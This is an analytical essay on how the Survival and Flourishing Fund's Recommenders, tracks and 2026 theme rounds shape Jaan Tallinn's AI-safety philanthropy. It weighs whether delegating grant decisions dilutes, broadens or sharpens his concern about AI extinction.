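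Zvi's published priorities predict the Freedom Track's choices better than the track's name does. He looked mainly for organisations that help keep AI from killing everyone. He valued those that influence the policies of governments and AI companies, along with unconventional technical research, especially "agent foundations", the mathematical study of what goals and reasoning are. RAND's centre, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and several small theoretical projects fit this description. He gave low priority to training new researchers because he expected others to fund it. MATS Research, which trains them, got $289,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Freedom Track.

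He also thinks organisations that pass donations on to others were clearly the wrong choice for funding within SFF. In 2024 the Main Track gave more than $1.1M to three of them (the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Manifund), while the Freedom Track gave them nothing.

The match isn't perfect. The Freedom Track also gave $200,000 to AI Safety Camp, a training programme, and Zvi was only one of the track's three members. He doesn't fully agree with MIRI's approach either, though he strongly believes people should fund it to do what it thinks best. He advises other donors to support MIRI if, and only if, they share its view of the world.

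### Who evaluated the 2026 applications?

SFF again planned six Main Track Recommenders and three on each of the other tracks. At least one Recommender, Liron Shapira, has identified himself, saying in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) that he was on the Main Track. Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about P(doom), which is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction.

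He told his readers that reducing the risk of extinction from AI was Tallinn's first priority, and urged anyone with a suitable project to apply. SFF lets Recommenders solicit applications, so they can affect which projects are considered as well as how much each one gets. An evaluator whose audience worries about extinction will presumably attract applicants who share that worry.

Zvi probably took part too. He wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, July 2026) that he had been part of SFF four times, up from the three he had counted by the end of the 2025 round. He doesn't mention which track he was on or whether his fourth role was as a Recommender.

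He also agreed to be an evaluator for the first round of Lightcone Commons, which expected to distribute about $20M. A donor who uses both services may therefore get some of the same opinions twice, although each funder on Lightcone Commons can choose which evaluators to follow, bring new ones or fund organisations directly. Evaluators there receive 2% of the money that goes through them.

### Why climate change, animals and human enhancement?

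In the Main Round, a climate project gets money only if at least one evaluator values it highly enough compared with the other applications. The three Theme Rounds of 2026, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, removed most of that competition. Each had its own budget of $2M to $4M and its own specialist Recommenders, who could consider only the applications assigned to their round. So whoever chose the themes had already decided that each of these causes would get some money.

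The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives two reasons for the rounds. It wanted to fund more varied organisations and expand into new causes, including some that might not have found support in earlier rounds. Its organisers also believe that a good future for "sentient beings", those able to feel, requires an ethos of compassion and humanity. Tallinn is the announced Funder for all three rounds, but SFF doesn't say whether he or its advisers picked the subjects.

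An organisation could apply to more than one round only if it submitted distinct projects, each with its own team, plan and budget. Speculators could move an application from the Main Round to a Theme Round if they thought it had a better chance there.

All three announcements mention AI, but the connection is much closer in some than in others.

*Climate change* has the loosest connection. SFF calls AI's present effect on the environment tiny on a global scale. It expects that AI could speed up the adoption of carbon-neutral energy but also increase demand for energy. SFF was particularly interested in using AI against climate change. But it also invited applications on carbon capture, farming, restoring ecosystems and political advocacy, so a reforestation project could win a grant without involving AI.

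SFF can justify its *animal welfare* round without AI, because it is highly confident that animals are sentient and its mission covers all sentient life. It also says that the way people treat animals today may influence the norms, laws and training objectives that shape AI systems, and so how those systems treat other beings later. Tallinn has a similar priority. According to Shapira, his constructive list includes "protective moralities", which might lead an AI that nobody can control to treat people well.

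This argument fits poorly with Tallinn's main fear, which is that developers can't choose the motives of their systems. If he's right, better laws on farm animals won't reliably produce a kinder AI, even if they help the animals. The argument is more convincing to someone who expects AI systems to absorb human values from what they learn. The round was also open to projects unrelated to AI, such as alternative proteins and lobbying for animals.

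*Human self-enhancement* is the only theme SFF presents as a response to extinction. SFF warns that AI could replace the human species entirely, and argues that more capable humans could keep pace with AI "both economically and ecologically". The round was for technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how people should use it. SFF sought Recommenders with expertise in areas including stem cells, mRNA treatments, brain-computer interfaces and brain preservation.

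Tallinn expects dangerous AI within years, not decades, but a child born with better genes next year wouldn't be doing research until the 2040s. Drugs or brain implants for adults could help sooner if they worked. Enhancement would be more useful if a pause came first, because people would have time to catch up. SFF's announcement doesn't make the round depend on a pause, though.

Together the three rounds would cost $6M to $12M, including $4M to $8M for climate change and animal welfare, the two themes with the weakest connection to extinction. SFF had forecast $20M to $40M for all its 2026 rounds, so it planned to spend 30% of the money on the three themes. Their actual share will probably be much smaller, because SFF recommended far more in the Main Round than it had planned.

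Applications for the three rounds closed between 10 June and 8 July 2026, and SFF expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November. No results had appeared as of 7 October 2026, so it's unknown how many of the winning projects relate to AI.

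## Does delegation dilute the donor's concerns or broaden them?

When a donor lets other people choose his grants, the results can differ from his own choices in several ways. *Dilution* means that a smaller share of the money goes to work on his threat model than he would have given. *Broadening* means that the money covers more threat models or remedies than he would have chosen. *Sharpening* means that evaluators who are more worried than he is give a larger share to work on his central fear, or more money to drastic remedies for it.

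Suppose a donor has $10M and would give $8M to preventing extinction by AI and $2M to biosecurity. The table shows what might happen if he delegates.

| | AI extinction | Biosecurity | Fairness | Climate | Share for AI extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donor decides alone | $8M | $2M | none | none | 80% |
| Dilution only | $5M | $5M | none | none | 50% |
| Broadening only | $8M | $1M | $0.5M | $0.5M | 80% |
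| Dilution and broadening | $5M | $2M | $2M | $1M | 50% |
| Sharpening | $9.5M | $0.5M | none | none | 95% |
| Broadening with a budget of $16M | $8M | $3M | $3M | $2M | 50% |

In the last row the share for AI extinction has fallen, but the amount hasn't. Whether the donor's main concern has lost money depends on whether he would have given the extra $6M without the evaluators. If he gives it only because they save him work, the new causes take no money from his main concern. If he would have given away $16M anyway, 80% of it would have been $12.8M, which is $4.8M more than his main concern gets now. This matters for Tallinn because SFF's rounds have grown so much since 2019 that a small share of a recent round can be more money than a large share of an early one.

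Delegation can also dilute a donor's concerns and sharpen them at the same time. The evaluators might cut the money for preventing AI extinction from $8M to $5M but spend $3M of it on campaigns for a halt, when the donor would have spent only $1M on them.

If delegation dilutes Tallinn's concerns, the panels should give a smaller share of the money to preventing extinction than he does when he chooses alone. If it broadens them, the panels should fund work on threats absent from his own gifts and statements. If it sharpens them, they should fund groups that demand more than he does. Each comparison requires knowing what he would have done without the panels. His documented direct gifts are too few to settle that, though his reasons for delegating help somewhat.

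### Why Tallinn lets other people choose

Before SFF existed, Tallinn explained much of his thinking in a public conversation with Nathan Labenz at Effective Altruism Global (2018), a conference in San Francisco. He had started with "one fairly crisp idea" of what might go wrong, in which an AI in a laboratory improves itself until nobody can turn it off. As more people entered the field, he heard other scenarios that seemed plausible. In one, AI systems reach human level without understanding themselves, so there is no sudden takeoff, but the world becomes unstable because humans are no longer its best planners.

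Tallinn looked for a bug in each argument, and if he couldn't find one, he gave its conclusion some probability. He said programming had made him humble, because programmers are often sure their code will work, then see it fail, fix the mistake and see it fail again. When Labenz asked where donors should put their money, Tallinn mentioned BERI but otherwise pointed to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. He thought anything he could add would be "strictly inferior" to its advice.

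Tallinn told Effective Altruism Global that his strategy for about ten years had been "to cultivate diversity in the ecosystem". He gave seed money to smart people who wanted to reduce existential risk, and gave more to those who stayed and became productive. By then he had supported somewhere between 10 and 20 organisations and projects. Since he was already seeking variety, a long list of grantees isn't good evidence that the Recommenders broadened his concerns.

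Tallinn also delegated because he wanted to scale up his giving soon. He thought there was a significant chance that the human economy wouldn't survive the arrival of human-level AI, and he saw no point in holding a fortune when money became meaningless. He asked BERI to help "institutionalize" him, but he couldn't easily give BERI more, because he would have made up too large a fraction of its funding unless other donors joined him. The S-Process suits both his wish to give more and the need for other donors. In a presentation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls it a process for "multi-funder delegation of public goods funding".

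Tallinn also worries about doing harm. When a commenter asked him about software that might make civilisation more resilient but could also be misused, he replied in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* that negative side effects could spoil the expected value of "pretty much all longtermist interventions" (attempts to improve the long-term future), because these often aim at effects several causal steps away.

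A rough calculation shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of reversing the effect, and that the harm would be as large as the hoped-for benefit. After *n* steps, the remaining fraction of the expected benefit is

(0.9 − 0.1)ⁿ

which is 80% for one step and 41% for four. In the later forum discussion of his AI investments, Tallinn said that "sign uncertainty", not knowing whether a project helps or hurts, comes up again and again in SFF's debates. Several people arguing about a grant may notice a bad step that one person missed. Under the champion rule, though, a Recommender who still likes the project can fund it anyway.

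Humility is a good reason to ask other people, but it doesn't settle how widely to spread the money. Say a donor thinks that one account of the danger is 60% likely to be right and another 40%. If every dollar did equal good however much he had already spent, he should put everything on the likelier one. Spreading only makes sense if the returns diminish. For example, if the good done grows with the square root of the money, he should divide it in proportion to the squared probabilities:

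0.6² : 0.4² = 0.36 : 0.16, or about 69% and 31%

Recommenders' curves record these diminishing returns, so the S-Process handles this part quite well. But the rival accounts Tallinn described in 2018 were both about AI that people can't control. His uncertainty between them justifies spreading money across different kinds of AI safety work, but it is a much weaker reason to make grants for fairness or climate change.

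### The argument for dilution

Someone who thinks that SFF dilutes Tallinn's concerns needs four premises:

1. He considers extinction by AI the most important problem.
2. A pause and limits on hardware are the remedies he most wants.
3. Left to himself, he would give these remedies more money than the panels do.
4. The panels give them less because the Recommenders value them less than he does.

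The ranking of extinction is the safest of the four, but Tallinn doesn't think AI is the only possible cause of extinction. At Effective Altruism Global he said that synthetic biology had "always been in a very close race with AI", because it is much cheaper and seems much easier to use for destruction. He considered AI worse because people can use intelligence to control biology but may not be able to control AI that way. A grant to SecureDNA therefore reduces AI's share of the funding, but it probably doesn't address a threat that Tallinn would have ignored.

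Some of the stranger grants may also be closer to Tallinn's own interests than they look. He said in the same conversation that he had invested in Nectome, a company working on brain preservation, which the 2026 round on human self-enhancement also covers. It would be a mistake to attribute every grant that isn't about AI to the Recommenders.

His preferred remedies are fairly clear as far as laws go, but the best law and the best use of a donation can be different things. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and that $1M of campaigning raises the chance of a treaty by 0.1 percentage points. The money then cuts the risk by

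10 × 0.001 = 0.01 percentage points

If $1M of research cuts the risk by 0.05 points, research is five times as good a use of the money as campaigning for the treaty, even though the treaty, if it passed, would cut the risk 200 times as much as that research. The point doesn't depend on these exact numbers, but a more persuasive campaign would reverse the ranking.

 The argument for dilution therefore can't go straight from his support for a pause to the grants he would want.

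It is harder to establish what Tallinn would fund on his own. The best evidence that delegation dilutes his concerns is that his funding for hardware nearly vanished once SFF stopped reserving a round for it. The evidence on an AI pause points the other way, since neither his known direct gifts nor the Initiative Committee's grants went to a campaign for one.

Tallinn could also have prevented much of the dilution. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has said that Funders "always have final say" over whether to carry out its recommendations, and he can move money between Recommenders during a round. If he saw the panels neglecting a pause and left the budgets alone, he may have been satisfied, trusted their judgement over his own, or disagreed but held back because there is little point in asking for advice and then overruling it. He would regret the dilution only in the last case, and nothing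 he has published shows how often that happens.

Several Recommenders want a halt at least as much as Tallinn does. Still, at least one pause group, PauseAI US, feels that SFF treated it badly. On Manifund, a website where projects raise money, it wrote "SFF main round did us dirty!" It isn't among the recipients of the 2025 or 2026 rounds, although its sister organisation PauseAI Global received a large grant in 2026. The complaint suggests that a shortage of applicants isn't the only reason pause campaigns received so little, but it doesn't show whether the Recommenders disliked the idea of a pause or just this group's plans.

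### Twelve evaluators or one network?

The argument for broadening is that twelve people notice more than one. How much more depends on how independent they are. Suppose that each Recommender has a 10% chance of recognising an unusual but excellent project. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one of them recognises it is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

If they all think alike, so that either everyone recognises it or nobody does, the chance stays at 10%.

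Independence has a cost under the champion rule. If each Recommender has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that the most mistaken of them will act. Discussion among the Recommenders lowers this risk but also makes their views more alike. This trade-off is awkward for Tallinn, who worries a lot about sign uncertainty, or whether a grant will do good or harm.

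Many of the publicly named Recommenders come from a fairly small circle. In 2021 they included Zvi, Habryka and Beth Barnes, who later founded METR. For 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund named three people on the Main Track: the blogger Scott Alexander, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, and Deger Turan, who runs Metaculus. Labenz, who first met Tallinn in 2010 and interviewed him in 2018, was on the Main Track in 2025. Tallinn admits that his collaborators mostly come from the places where he first found people who understood AI safety.

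The Fairness Track is the clearest exception, with members from universities and Hugging Face. But it had the least money per person in 2025, so the evaluators furthest from Tallinn's usual circle had the smallest effect on the grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to search more widely. When it was recruiting for 2026, it asked for names and for "networks we should be looking into". It posted this request on LessWrong, whose readers already know many of SFF's grantees, though it may well have asked elsewhere too.

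New evaluators also can't fund people who never apply. In the second half of 2023, Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used different groups of Recommenders at the same time, but SFF says their applicant pools were similar. A second panel with a similar pool can judge the same projects differently, but it won't find many that the first panel never saw.

Speculators can help with this by bringing in applicants from their own circles. Aaronson asked his blog's readers to suggest charities for his $200,000, especially ones that were small, unknown and unappreciated. But he also wanted charities that would appeal to "someone who thinks the way I do", and he modelled the scheme on Alexander's own grants programme. So although he looked beyond the usual grantees, he was still asking much the same group of readers.

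The strongest published criticism of the network came from Zvi, who wrote after the 2021 round that effective altruism had largely captured the process. One other Recommender shared many of his concerns, but Zvi thought the two of them had mostly failed to convey their central points to the rest.

A reader objected to Zvi's remark that some people would find this horrifying. Zvi answered in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* that he was acknowledging people who really do see effective altruism that way, and that they should think better of SFF because it was in many ways an unusually virtuous example of the approach. His answer defends the Recommenders' conduct but doesn't resolve the complaint about independence, because honest people with similar assumptions can still overlook the same projects.

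### Does an unusual idea need a friend on the panel?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures for 2025 show how many grants depended on a single panel. The table sorts the 88 grants for which the fund gave a breakdown by contributor.

| Largest panel's share of the grant | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 30 | $4.5M (13%) |
| At least 90%, but not all | 16 | $10.0M (29%) |
| Less than 90% | 42 | $19.8M (58%) |

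More than half of the grants, with 42% of the money, each came almost entirely from one panel, as one would expect if the panels had different favourites. But turn-taking probably makes their preferences look more different than they are.

The 30 grants with only one contributor were also small, averaging about $150,000, compared with about $510,000 for the others. Some went to organizations doing unusual work, such as the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute ($85,000) and the Open Memetics Institute ($100,000). But a grant with a single contributor was not necessarily for unorthodox work. The largest, $754,000, went to SecureBio, and others went to established organizations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and MATS Research.

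The champion rule can protect an unpopular idea, but only if at least one Recommender has come across it and has time to understand it. Applicants don't have to be friends with a Recommender, but having a mutual friend helps a lot, because busy evaluators rely on people they trust.

SFF also builds in some of the variety before any Recommender sees an application. According to SFF's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the organisers gave the Main Track a larger budget because they hoped its grants would together support "fairness, freedom, and many other values". If Tallinn approved the tracks and Theme Rounds himself, the variety is partly his own choice rather than a side effect of delegation.

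In 2018 Tallinn said he preferred non-profits to companies because anyone who pursues two targets at once, such as profit and the good of the world, won't be great at either. The same reasoning would also favour separate tracks, with fairness given its own panel, over asking every Recommender to weigh fairness against extinction. But in 2025 the Recommenders crossed between tracks so freely that the tracks only partly kept the aims apart.

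### Evaluators who are more worried than the donor

If delegation sharpened Tallinn's concerns anywhere, it was probably in the 2025 grant to MIRI. He has neither endorsed nor rejected MIRI's plan for a treaty, so the grant went further than his public position.

He might have made the same grant himself, though. He has supported MIRI for many years, and at Effective Altruism Global he recalled checking the arguments of "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute", as MIRI was then called, and finding them solid. The grant counts as sharpening only if he would have given less himself, which his history with MIRI makes doubtful.

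PauseAI Global is a slightly better case, because Moskovitz appears to have funded it in 2026 as well. If both donors drew on the same Recommenders, then Recommenders who thought highly of PauseAI would explain Moskovitz's gift better than Tallinn's own views about a pause would. Shapira could have been one of those Recommenders, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list doesn't show which Recommenders supported which grant.

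Evaluators who share Tallinn's worries can also make his beliefs look better supported than they are. Yudkowsky did much to persuade him that AI was dangerous, and in 2025 two of MIRI's leaders helped to distribute his money. If they agree with him about extinction, that is only weak confirmation, because his view came partly from their organisation. Their disagreement would be more informative. When someone from MIRI declines to fund a project that claims to prevent extinction, Tallinn learns that even a person who shares his fear doubts the project would work.
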